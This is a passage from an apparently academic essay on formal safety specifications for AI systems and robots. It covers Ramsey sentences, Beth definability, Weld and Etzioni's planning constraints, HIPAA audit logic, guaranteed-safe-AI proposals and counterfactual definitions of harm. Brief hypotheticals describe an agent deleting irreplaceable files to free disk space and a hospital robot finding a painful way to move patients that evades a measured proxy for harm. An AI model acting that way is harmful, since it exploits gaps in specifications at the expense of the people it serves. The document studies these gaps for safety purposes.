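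Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the triviality depends on how one reads Russell. If our knowledge singles out a structure up to isomorphism (a one-to-one pairing that preserves all the relations), it is far from trivial, because it describes how the objects are related, though it does not identify them. A person might know in this sense exactly how many of the ward's actions harmed someone who had not consented, but they would still need the labelling to know that they had counted harmful actions.

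### When some of the words keep their meaning

A hospital that connects Consents to a signed form has at least one predicate that Newman's construction can't rearrange. Most of the later debate concerns such mixed cases, in which observational predicates keep their meanings and variables replace only the theoretical ones. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that keeping the observational meanings fixed does not help much. In a passage that Ketland quotes, they claim that if a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is true, provided the number of objects is right. The rest of physics would then become "mere mathematical truths".

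Ketland found the claim very nearly correct. He showed that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that matches all the observable facts and contains a suitable number of unobservable objects. A theory could lack such a model even if all its observational consequences were true, because first-order statements cannot always describe an infinite collection completely. This difference disappears if the observable facts concern only finitely many patients and actions, as on a ward.

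*The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), a blog post, criticizes two opposite misstatements of the result. Some people think that the Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are, and others think that its content beyond empirical correctness is more than a matter of number. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) adds that the conclusion remains much the same under various changes to the definitions. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, defends the Ramsey sentence by arguing that the charge of triviality ignores the central role of observation. He is right that a theory with observational predicates makes claims that could be false, but on this defence they could be false because of the predicates that kept their meanings. Peter Ainsworth reviewed the replies to Newman in 2009 and found none of them adequate.

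For the robot, the result depends on which predicates the hospital grounds. If it grounds only Does and Consents, the Ramsey sentence is true whatever the robot does, because we can still count every action as permitted and harmless. If the hospital grounds Harms as well, only Permitted becomes a variable:

∃P [ ∀a (Does(a) → P(a)) ∧ ∀a ∀p (P(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) → Consents(a,p)) ]

The Ramsey sentence, which replaces Permitted with a variable P, is equivalent to the consent requirement, Does(a) ∧ Harms(a,p) → Consents(a,p). The earlier derivation shows that the requirement follows from the Ramsey sentence. Conversely, if the requirement is true, the Ramsey sentence is true as well, because P can be true of exactly the actions the robot does. The hospital can therefore still check everything it could check before the replacement. Ketland proves the general result that a theory and its Ramsey sentence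 imply the same statements in the vocabulary that keeps its meaning.

### An exact test for one term

The hospital may still hope to avoid grounding Harms, since the rules might determine it once the other predicates are grounded. The Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa proposed an exact test for this in 1900. The other terms do not fix a term if two models of the rules have the same objects and interpret every other symbol the same way, but interpret that term differently.

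The world with the injection, the mopping and Ana provides such a pair for every predicate in the robot's rules. Each row of the table changes one predicate and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Predicate | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Does | the injection | nothing |
| Permitted | the injection and the mopping | the injection only |
| Harms | (injection, Ana) | nothing |
| Consents | (injection, Ana) | (injection, Ana) and (mopping, Ana) |

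Both rules remain true after any one of these changes. In the Harms row, the two models are the same in what the robot does, what is permitted and what Ana consented to, but the needle hurts her in only one of them. Someone who knew everything about the other three predicates could not work out whether it hurts her.

Padoa's method shows when a term is left open. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that it never misses a case in first-order logic. As *Beth's theorem and Craig's theorem* puts the result, a theory implicitly defines a symbol if and only if one can deduce an explicit definition of the symbol from it. Implicit definition means that once the other symbols have their interpretations, only one interpretation of this symbol fits. An explicit definition of Harms would be a statement

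∀a ∀p (Harms(a,p) ↔ φ(a,p))

where ↔ means "if and only if" and φ is a formula that does not contain Harms.

*Three classical theorems*, a set of lecture slides, gives "less than" on the real numbers as an example. If addition and multiplication are given, and < must be an ordering that respects both in the usual way, only one relation fits. Its explicit definition is that a < b if and only if a + z² = b for some nonzero z. On a smaller set of numbers, the same requirements can leave a choice. Among the numbers p + q√2, where p and q are fractions, either √2 or −√2 can be counted as positive. Both orderings have the same addition and multiplication, so Padoa's method shows that these operations do not fix "less than" there.

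Renaming a single predicate turns Padoa's idea into something a theorem prover can check. Call the specification T. Make a copy, T′, in which Harms becomes Harms′ and every other symbol stays as it is. Then ask whether T and T′ together imply Harms(a,p) ↔ Harms′(a,p) for every a and p. If they do, the other terms fix Harms. For the robot, T′ contains line (1) again and

(2′) Permitted(a) ∧ Harms′(a,p) → Consents(a,p)

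and the equivalence does not follow, as the table has already shown.

When the equivalence does follow, the proof also leads to the definition. According to nLab's *Beth definability theorem*, modern proofs of Beth's theorem use either Robinson's consistency theorem or Craig's interpolation theorem. Craig's theorem is that if one statement implies another, some statement φ is implied by the first, implies the second, and contains only non-logical symbols that occur in both. Let T be a single statement, and let a and p name a particular action and person. Suppose T and T′ together imply Harms(a,p) → Harms′(a,p). Then T ∧ Harms(a,p) implies T′ → Harms′(a,p). Harms′ does not occur in the first of these statements and Harms does not occur in the second, so φ(a,p) contains neither. T therefore implies Harms(a,p) → φ(a,p), and T′ implies φ(a,p) → Harms′(a,p). Renaming Harms′ back to Harms shows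 that T also implies φ(a,p) → Harms(a,p), so T implies that Harms and φ are equivalent.

If a specification is in first-order logic and its other terms fix the meaning of "harm", then a definition of harm in those terms follows from the axioms. So an author is mistaken to claim that the axioms of such a specification jointly pin down harm but that nobody could define it in the other terms. The hospital would then need to ask the same question about the terms in the definition.

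*Beth definability* notes that the theorem fails if one considers only finite models, an exception that matters in practice. Imagine a row of beds in which the first has no monitor and each later bed has one exactly when the bed before it has none. In any finite row this rule determines which beds have monitors, yet no first-order formula that mentions only the order of the beds picks them out in rows of every length. Padoa's method is still reliable when it gives a negative answer, since two small models that differ only in Harms are enough to show that the other terms don't determine it.

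### Lewis on terms with one realiser

David Lewis thought that scientific theories often fix the meanings of their new terms. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970), he counts a theory's old terms as those people understood before the theory was introduced, whether or not they are observational. If one replaces the new terms with variables, any set of entities that satisfies the resulting formula is a realisation of the theory. Lewis proposes that if there is exactly one realisation, the new terms name its members. If there is none, they name nothing, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, although he allows that a near-realisation may sometimes be good enough. If there are several realisations, he again holds that the terms name nothing, because any choice among them would be arbitrary.

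*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* gives a simpler illustration, in which a detective tells a story about three culprits called X, Y and Z. We later find that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and perhaps of no other three people. It can single them out because its other words have their ordinary meanings. If we replaced those words with variables too, the story would also be true of the three planets.

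Lewis discusses a proof by the philosopher John Winnie that no scientific theory can have just one realisation. He accepts the proof but denies that it affects his proposal, because Winnie lets some old terms change their meaning. "Is bigger than", for instance, could mean something new when applied to unobserved things. Lewis keeps the meanings of the old terms fixed everywhere. He would reply similarly to Newman, and the reply is a good one for a theory whose readers already understand most of the words.

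The robot's rules do not meet his standard. If Harms is the only new term and the other three are held fixed, any relation realises the rules as long as, for permitted actions, it holds only where the person consents. The table contains two such relations, so by his standard Harms names nothing. Frege's objection applies here too, because if we interpret Harms as whatever relation makes the rules true, the robot did not break them by injecting Ben.

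A specification can avoid both problems if its author separates facts about harm from demands on the robot. The facts might be that burns harm people, that harm can happen while somebody is asleep, and that a harmed person is worse off than before. We would then use Lewis's method to look for the relation that fits these facts, with "burns", "asleep" and "worse off" in their usual senses, and line (2) would apply to whatever relation we found. This could work for a dozen axioms, provided the old terms keep their meanings. They keep them if only Harms is renamed to G3, and the axioms then fix G3 as well as they fixed Harms. But if every predicate becomes a G-symbol and nothing outside the text grounds any of them, Lewis's method has no old terms to work from.

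### Natural properties

The three planets fitted the robot's rules because any set of pairs counted as a relation. One might object that (Mercury, Mars) is an arbitrary list that nobody would mean by "harms". Carnap had already seen this difficulty in the *Aufbau* and restricted his relations to "founded" ones, which correspond to something one can experience. In the 1980s Lewis similarly argued that some properties, such as mass and charge, are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use.

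Philosophers disagree about whether a defender of structural knowledge is entitled to such a restriction. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that even with the restriction, the Ramsey sentence would be an implausible account of a theory's structural content.

The robot's rules allow a more direct check. Suppose we admit only properties and relations that meet some standard of naturalness, however strict, and that doing and consenting meet it. If P is the same property as D, and H the same relation as C, then line (1) becomes D(a) → D(a) and line (2) becomes D(a) ∧ C(a,p) → C(a,p). Both are true whatever D and C are. No restriction on which relations we admit can therefore exclude reading Harms as consent unless it also excludes consent itself.

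A specification with many more axioms might avoid such coincidences, and naturalness could then help choose among the remaining readings. But naturalness seems better suited to physics than to hospitals. Tissue damage is presumably a more natural relation than harm because it doesn't depend on anyone's interests, so the most natural reading that fits the axioms might well leave out humiliation or theft. I expect naturalness to help little with a dozen axioms about harm.

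### Hayes on dense bodies of axioms

Patrick Hayes, an AI researcher, made the most practical case for structure. In his naive physics papers, which began in 1978, he proposed to write down in logic what ordinary people know about liquids, supports, containers and other parts of the everyday physical world. He wanted the theory to be dense, with many axioms for each concept. In a sparse theory, a convincing name can hide that a symbol might stand for something much simpler than its author had in mind. As more axioms are added, fewer readings fit, and those that do must share more of the intended structure.

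Hayes was right that additional axioms exclude readings. Adding that one patient consented to a harmless action excluded the family. But density cannot remove the readings in Newman's proof, which works for any number of axioms. If the intended model satisfies a million axioms, so does a copy of it made from any other collection of the same size. Density is also hard to measure, because an author can write A ∧ B as one axiom or as two. A specification with twelve axioms and six predicates has two axioms per predicate, far fewer than Hayes had in mind.

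The prospects are better if some of the predicates are grounded. Suppose a ward has four actions and three patients, so there are twelve action-patient pairs and 2¹² = 4,096 possible readings of Harms. The hospital has instruments that detect when the robot pierces, burns or touches somebody, and it adds three axioms:

(4) Pierces(a,p) → Harms(a,p)

(5) Burns(a,p) → Harms(a,p)

(6) Harms(a,p) → Touches(a,p)

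Suppose the instruments record piercing or burning for three of the pairs and touching for seven, including those three. The axioms then make Harms true of those three pairs and false of the five pairs without touching. They leave the other four undecided, so Harms has 2⁴ = 16 possible readings. More axioms of this kind could leave only one reading on this ward. By Beth's theorem, they would fix Harms in every possible model only if they implied a definition of Harms in the grounded terms.

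Lewis pointed out that strengthening a theory raises the risk that nothing realises it. Axiom (6) excludes harm by poisoned food. If the hospital adds the true statement that such food harms people, no reading of Harms will satisfy both once the robot serves a poisoned meal without touching the patient.

Lewis would conclude that Harms names nothing, because sixteen readings are too many. An engineer can still use the specification. It follows from (4), (5) and the robot's two rules that the robot must have consent before it pierces or burns anybody, and the hospital can check this without deciding what else counts as harm. Axiom (6) does not restrict the robot further, because we can always read Harms as just piercing or burning. The axiom would matter if the hospital added a duty to help, such as a rule that the robot must carry out any request that harms nobody. The robot would then have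 to carry out every request that involves no touching, and the hospital would have reason to worry about the poisoned food.

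## Safety specifications that leave harm and consent undefined

An engineer can use a specification in which Harms has sixteen possible readings if she knows which requirements hold under all sixteen. The following procedure finds those requirements in both the robot's rules and published specifications.

1. List the signature.
2. Sort every symbol as mathematical, defined, grounded or undefined.
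3. Replace each undefined symbol with an arbitrary name wherever it occurs.
4. State which behaviour the specification still excludes, whatever the new names mean.

Mathematical symbols, such as ≤, have a fixed standard meaning. A defined symbol has a definition in the specification, so we can replace it with that definition and sort the symbols in the definition. If two definitions refer only to each other, both symbols count as undefined. A symbol counts as grounded only if somebody can name the sensor, program, record or person that determines its value. Any other symbol is undefined.

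On the ward with the extra axioms, the action log settles Does, signed forms settle Consents, and instruments settle Pierces, Burns and Touches. Nothing settles Permitted, and axioms (4) to (6) restrict Harms without fixing it. After the third step, the rules are:

(1) Does(a) → G1(a)

(2) G1(a) ∧ G2(a,p) → Consents(a,p)

(4) Pierces(a,p) → G2(a,p)

(5) Burns(a,p) → G2(a,p)

(6) G2(a,p) → Touches(a,p)

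For the fourth step, we choose the most lenient reading of each new name. Suppose G1 is true only of the actions the robot does, and G2 only of piercing and burning. As long as the instruments record touching whenever they record piercing or burning, the rules require only what we already derived, that the robot must have consent before it pierces or burns anybody. The word "Harms" also suggested protection from poisoning, humiliation and theft, which the renamed rules don't provide. In a larger specification, a reading that is lenient for one rule may be strict for another, so a program may have to search the possible readings.

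The few texts examined here were hand-picked, and each either prints its formulas or openly discusses how to specify harm, so they can't show how common undefined terms are in safety specifications.

### The First Law of Robotics as a planning constraint

Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could obey something like it. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway.

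They introduced two kinds of constraint, called dont-disturb and restore. Let W₀ be a description of the world before the plan starts and Wⱼ a description after its j-th action. Let C be a condition such as "f is a file", let Cθ be the result of putting particular names for the variables in C, and let W ⊨ Cθ mean that Cθ follows from the description W. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action and every choice of names,

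if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

So whatever met the condition at the start must still meet it after every step. The agent need not repair violations that were already there. The weaker constraint, restore(C), concerns only the final description Wₙ and gives way to the agent's goal G:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The constraint restore(compressed(f)) lets the agent uncompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the mail again afterwards. If an order can only succeed by leaving a file uncompressed, the agent obeys the order. But a dont-disturb constraint takes priority over orders, so the agent must refuse an order it can't carry out without violating it.

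Their main example protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

where ∨ means "or". Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex to free some space. Deletion makes isa(paper.tex, file) false, so the planner works out that the action breaks the constraint unless the file is on tape. It then has four possible responses. It can ignore the problem if the deletion's effect was already true at the start, which is not the case here. If an action has the bad effect only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false, but deletion has its effect unconditionally. The two responses left are to back up the file first or to look for another way to free space.

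The word "harm" doesn't occur in any of these formulas. Both constraints have definitions, so renaming them G1 and G2 wouldn't change how the planner works. Whoever commands the agent supplies the condition C, and the conditions in the examples concern tapes, files and compression, which a computer can check. Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent an explicit model of harm, such as a ranking of all possible states of the world, but objected that the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one.

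A hospital might try to put harm back into the specification by writing dont-disturb(¬harmed(p)). The planner works from a description of the initial state, which Weld and Etzioni assume is complete and correct. It also has a description of each action that lists every change the action makes. Weld and Etzioni ban general axioms about the domain, so the planner can't infer harmed(Ana) from burned(Ana). It would avoid only actions whose descriptions list harmed(p) as an effect. If no description does, every plan satisfies the constraint, including one that burns Ana. What counts as harm therefore depends on whoever writes the action descriptions as well as whoever writes the constraint.

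The dont-disturb constraints also don't require the robot to prevent harm. A plan with no actions satisfies every one, so the constraints allow the robot to watch Ana fall out of bed. Weld and Etzioni suggested extending the constraints to what other people do, but expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying and feared it might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

The paper's English explanation of dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) describes a stronger constraint than the formula expresses. The explanation is that the constraint forbids the agent to change whether P is true of anything. Taken literally, the paper's definition makes this constraint empty, because a contradiction never follows from a consistent description of the initial state, so the "if" part of the definition is never true. Two separate constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), would have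 the described effect.

They did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm, and ended by asking whether such constraints were the right way to represent it. Their method works well for a user who can say what must stay true in terms the agent's model already contains, but it doesn't help a user who can only say "don't hurt anybody".

### Consent and purpose in health privacy law

A law can't leave its conditions for each user to fill in, but privacy laws use many words such as "purpose" and "believes". Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, studied the Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Their program checks a hospital's records against the rules after the event. They divide predicates into objective ones, which a program can decide from the records or by calculation,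 and subjective ones, which need human input.

One of their example policies allows a hospital to send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. Slightly shortened, the formula is:

send(p₁,p₂,m) ∧ purp(m,u) ∧ tagged(m,q,t) ∧ attr_in(t,phi) → (inrole(p₂,doc(q)) ∧ purp_in(u,treatment)) ∨ ◇consents(q,a)

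The part before the arrow describes the case in which p₁ sends p₂ a message m that has purpose label u and is tagged as containing item t of patient q's protected health information (phi). The symbol ◇ means "at some time up to now", and a is the act of sending that information. Unlike the robot's rules, this formula requires consent to come before the action.

Here the predicate consents is objective, because the hospital logs each consent. The only subjective predicate in the formula is purp_in, which holds when one purpose is a special case of another, as surgery is of treatment. Suppose we rename it G1. Compliance depends on whether the recipient is the patient's doctor, whether the purpose is treatment and whether the patient has consented. The policy forbids three of the eight combinations of answers. If nobody decides when G1 holds, the policy still forbids two of them, which cover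 sending the information without consent to somebody who isn't the patient's doctor, whatever the purpose. The third is sending it without consent to the patient's own doctor for a purpose other than treatment, which the hospital can now do freely because we can count any purpose as treatment.

The program similarly replaces every atom (a predicate with its arguments) that it can decide with "true" or "false", then simplifies the formula and passes what remains to a person. In one worked example, A sends B a message about C's medication with the purpose label "test". B isn't C's doctor and C hasn't consented, so the formula simplifies to "false" whether or not a test is a kind of treatment, and the program reports a violation. If B were C's doctor and nobody had ruled on the purpose, the formula would simplify to purp_in(test,treatment), which an auditor would have to decide. Both results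 assume that the log is complete up to that time.

Garg and colleagues count 881 atoms in their formalisation of the 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting information. Of these, 303 are objective and 578 are subjective. They estimate that a modest design effort, such as standardising message formats, would let software decide 402 of the subjective atoms. That would leave 176, or 20% of the total, for people. Counted by clause, the result is more uneven:

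| Atoms in a clause that software could decide after the design effort | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| all | 17 |
| at least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| at least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| some, but under 50% | 8 |
| none | 6 |

These are counts of occurrences, so a predicate that appears in ten places is counted ten times. Five long clauses contain 219 of the 578 subjective atoms and 197 of the 402 that software could take over. Three of the five have 37, 37 and 38 subjective atoms, which suggests that the same long condition recurs in each. The totals also don't measure how much work auditors would have, because Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause applies in practice.

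"Subjective" in their sense is different from "undefined". HIPAA lets a hospital give information to the police if the hospital believes that a death was suspicious. No program can read that belief off the log, but the hospital can appoint somebody to decide and to record the decision, which grounds the predicate in a human judge. The predicate is undefined only if nobody decides. In practice that may happen often, because getting a decision costs money. In an example from the slides *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, an auditor has $3,000 per cycle and each inspection costs $100, so she can inspect 30 out of 100 accesses to patient records. For the other 70, nobody finds out whether the purpose was treatment or curiosity, so renaming the purpose G1 would make no difference to enforcement.

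The predicate tagged is objective only in the sense that software can read tags. The sender attaches them, and Garg and colleagues warn that they may not match the message. An employee who sends Ana's diagnosis without a tag escapes the policy. In another example, they use a predicate contains, which is true if the message itself contains the information. They class it as subjective because messages may be written in ordinary language. The hospital has to choose between a predicate it can check easily and one that captures what the law covers.

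A later policy logic, presented in *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015), makes the sorting partly mechanical. A table in the audit log determines each predicate, and a log fits a policy only if it has a table for every predicate the policy mentions. A missing table therefore shows that a predicate is ungrounded. The logic also has a third answer, "unknown", for tables that may still grow. Having a table does not guarantee that its entries are true, since a clerk can fill a table called "consents" without asking any patients.

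### Rules that language models write

HIPAA already had its wording before anyone formalised it. For a new AI system, someone has to choose the words, and some researchers now use language models for part of this. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a system that does so for autonomous driving. An expert states a goal in English, such as responding correctly to a sudden obstacle on the road. A language model lists conditions that could bring this about, such as emergency braking, merges the ones that overlap and translates the result into first-order logic.

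The language model also judges which conditions are necessary for the goal and which sets of them are sufficient. It uses the English wording because Rehan and colleagues observed that language models reason better in English than in formulas. The formulas are only for verification. Software checks them for syntax errors and contradictions with existing rules, and tests whether the required safety properties still hold.

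The judgement that braking is necessary may therefore have no counterpart in the formal rules. The translation might produce predicates called Brakes and RespondsCorrectly, which most readers will see as connected. If we rename them G1 and G2, the connection remains only if the rules entail it. We can use a theorem prover to check whether they entail G2(d) → G1(d), meaning that a driver d who has property G2 must also have G1. If they don't, the claim of necessity is supported only by the language model's interpretation of the English.

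Checking for contradictions doesn't help much with undefined terms either. A new rule whose predicates occur nowhere else can hardly contradict the old rules, so the least defined vocabulary passes most easily. Rehan and colleagues include "semantic grounding checks", which confirm that predicates and variables correspond to valid entities in the system. Such a check could catch a rule about a sensor that the car doesn't have. But the system may list "driver awareness" as an entity and still have no way to tell whether the driver is aware.

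Merging conditions can also move content into names. In their example, "Driver maintains control of the vehicle" and "Driver is aware of surrounding traffic" become one condition joined by "and". Translating this with two predicates would let the car check control and awareness separately. A single predicate would distinguish them only in its name, as happened with HarmsWithoutConsent.

Even translating requirements into formal language is difficult. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of agents that use language models to plan and act. They report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into a standard planning language kept the meaning of the original. Newer models may well do better, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims the lowest rating for certainty. Better translation wouldn't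 solve the problem of undefined terms, because even a perfect translation of "never harm a patient" would contain Harms without specifying what counts as harm.

In the review, a safety property is a formula of temporal logic over basic statements about the agent's actions and states. This works well for the requirement that an agent authenticate itself before it opens any data. Both events are calls to software tools, so we can tell from the agent's record whether they happened and in what order, and renaming both predicates wouldn't make the rule harder to enforce. But we can't tell from a record of tool calls whether an email the agent sent hurt the person who received it. None of the approaches in the review combined semantic grounding with soundness, completeness, scalability and usefulness to the user.

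### Harm in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the most ambitious plans for formal specifications of AI behaviour in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

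They acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Turning "never take actions that may plausibly harm a human" into a formal specification, they write, would require formal definitions of both harm and causation. They also call harm a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases. Vagueness is less serious than lack of grounding, because the specification can still exclude the clear cases of harm if judges agree on them and answer "unknown" for the rest. Without grounding, nothing settles any case, so there are no clear cases to exclude.

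Some of the applications they propose avoid the word, and others depend on it. The descriptions are short and written in English rather than formulas, so the sorting below is one reasonable reading of them.

| System | Central term in the requirement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| program that translates code | the new program is equivalent to the old one | mathematical, for a given account of what the programs do |
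| computer login | correct credentials | grounded by the stored credentials |
| DNA synthesiser | certain pathogens | grounded once somebody supplies a list of sequences |
| household robot | no harm to humans | undefined |
| medical adviser | precise and effective treatment | undefined |

The world model must be detailed enough to express the specification. For the household robot, it covers the layouts of homes, the tasks and the constraints on the robot, but the description doesn't mention harm to people. A developer would have to add a variable for harm or define harm in terms of other variables, and we could then ask the same question about those. Dalrymple and colleagues allow variables that are quite remote from observation, such as how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. That could serve as a definition, but nobody can look up a hypothetical group's verdict,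 so the developer would still need a way to estimate it.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to specify harm. A developer can sometimes define it for one setting, as when a specification for medical research limits how toxic a new molecule may be. Safety can also be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, a developer can state that a car must not hit anybody without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed general causal definitions of harm, and a specification can use a neural network as a predicate. A developer could also try to learn the specification from human choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources would fit more than one account of what people want.

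A proxy for harm is something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. They worry about proxies because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the hospital counts an action as harmful if it leaves a mark on the skin. This may work while nurses lift the patients. A robot that searches for the fastest permitted way to move a patient may find one that hurts a great deal but leaves no mark.

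Another approach is to write conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The hospital could require consent for every touch:

(7) Does(a) ∧ Touches(a,p) → Consents(a,p)

This rule contains only grounded predicates, so there is nothing to rename. Together with axiom (6), by which all harm involves touching, it implies that the robot harms nobody without consent. The undefined term is now in axiom (6) instead of the rule. The robot can follow (7), but to know that (7) is enough, the hospital still has to find out whether all harm involves touching, and the poisoned meal shows that it doesn't. Rule (7) is still an improvement because the hospital can enforce it today and argue about (6) separately.

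Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, where the specification encodes everything that humans might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, logic with "uninterpreted" neural components at level 4 and hand-written rules for comprehensive properties at level 6. The ranking shows how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded. For comprehensive properties, much of the difficulty is in that "if". A page of hand-written axioms about harm that nobody has grounded may exclude less than a level 3 rule about collisions. (The word "uninterpreted" is a trap here. At level 4 it seems to mean that nobody has worked out how the network reaches its verdicts, whereas Garg and colleagues use it for predicates that a machine can't decide.)

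The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90%. The reply is reasonable, but it concerns the accuracy of the model. If the specification leaves Harms undefined, 90% is the probability of satisfying a formula about G2, which is a guarantee against harm only to the extent that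 G2 is connected to actual harm.

The other objection is that nobody knows how to write such specifications. They answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't peculiar to theirs. This is true, but the difficulty matters more for their approach, because a proof gives people a reason to stop checking. A company that tests its robot on a ward instead of relying on a proof may notice that patients are in pain even if its specification doesn't mention pain. They also expect progress in AI to help, since AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. Finding such cases seems the most useful. If two definitions of harm both fit the axioms but classify a poisoned meal differently, the axioms leave that case open, and a person can decide it. An AI system that proposed another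 hundred axioms in undefined terms would help much less. Results reviewed by Dantas and colleagues suggest that in 2026 researchers were still some way from being able to leave the writing to machines.

### Every specification has primitives

One objection to this procedure is that every specification must leave some symbols undefined. Definitions use other words, so a chain of them must stop, loop or continue forever. If renaming shows that "Harms" is undefined, it should show the same for "TrackOccupied" in a railway specification and "send" in the HIPAA policy.

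Renaming exposes all three equally as far as the formulas go, but a primitive fails the test only if nothing outside the formulas determines when it applies either. A detector on the line determines whether TrackOccupied is true, and a mail server's log does the same for send. An auditor can decide purp_in, even though no program can. These symbols therefore need no definition in the specification. Nothing outside the formulas determines when Harms applies in the robot's two rules.

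An ungrounded primitive may do no damage. For example, "permitted" can stay undefined without weakening the robot's consent requirement. The fourth step reveals this because it involves checking what the specification excludes, not just counting undefined symbols. The count is a poor guide because a single undefined symbol could make one specification useless while another with forty could be sound.

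The stage at which one applies the procedure also matters. Garg and colleagues describe the HIPAA clauses as a template in which a hospital replaces general roles such as "covered entity" with actual ones such as "doctor" or "nurse". Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb is also a template, with a blank for the condition. A template is supposed to have blanks, so it is fairer to test the version that controls a working system, where somebody should have filled them in.

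A grounded symbol may still have a misleading name. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding heat sources. The procedure would pass a predicate called Person in that robot's specification, because a heat sensor determines whether it applies. McDermott's milder remedy works better here. If the robot's makers had called the predicate WarmObject, reporters might have asked how the robot would respond to a radiator or to somebody under a thick blanket.

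## Formal definitions of harm and the terms they rest on

A hospital whose rules leave "harms" undefined can define it. The word would then count as a defined symbol under the sorting procedure, and renaming it could not remove any content. Earlier philosophical work had not made a definition look promising. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who in 2012 found the existing accounts of harm "a mess" and recommended replacing the notion with better-behaved ones. Ten years later, two groups nevertheless published exact definitions using causal models, which describe what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

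### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with a disease that kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% recover, but Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, because none of the patients who die after it would have survived untreated.

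Recovery rates can't express that reason, but a structural causal model can. Such a model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors. To find out what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, we keep the patient's background factors as they are, change the treatment and compute the outcome again. In this model, each patient has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. The outcome Y is 1 for recovery and 0 for death:

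- with no treatment, Y = 1 if the patient is robust
- with treatment 1, Y = 1 if the patient is robust or not resistant
- with treatment 2, Y = 1 if the patient is not allergic

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a, in context x and with outcome y, as

h(a,x,y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a,x,y) · max{0, U(ā,x,y*) − U(a,x,y)}

ā is a default action, and Y_ā is the outcome the same patient would have had under it. The sum runs over the possible values y* of that outcome (an integral replaces it if outcomes are continuous). U is the patient's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The "max" sets the difference to zero whenever the patient would have been no better off under the default.

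Let the default be no treatment, and let U be 1 for recovery and 0 for death. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must not have been robust and would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but there is still a 50% chance that the patient was robust, so the harm is 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

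Reversing the subtraction inside the "max" gives the benefit, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, the same as the rise in the recovery rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. A program that maximises expected utility therefore ranks the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the program should avoid harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

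### Default utilities and actual causes

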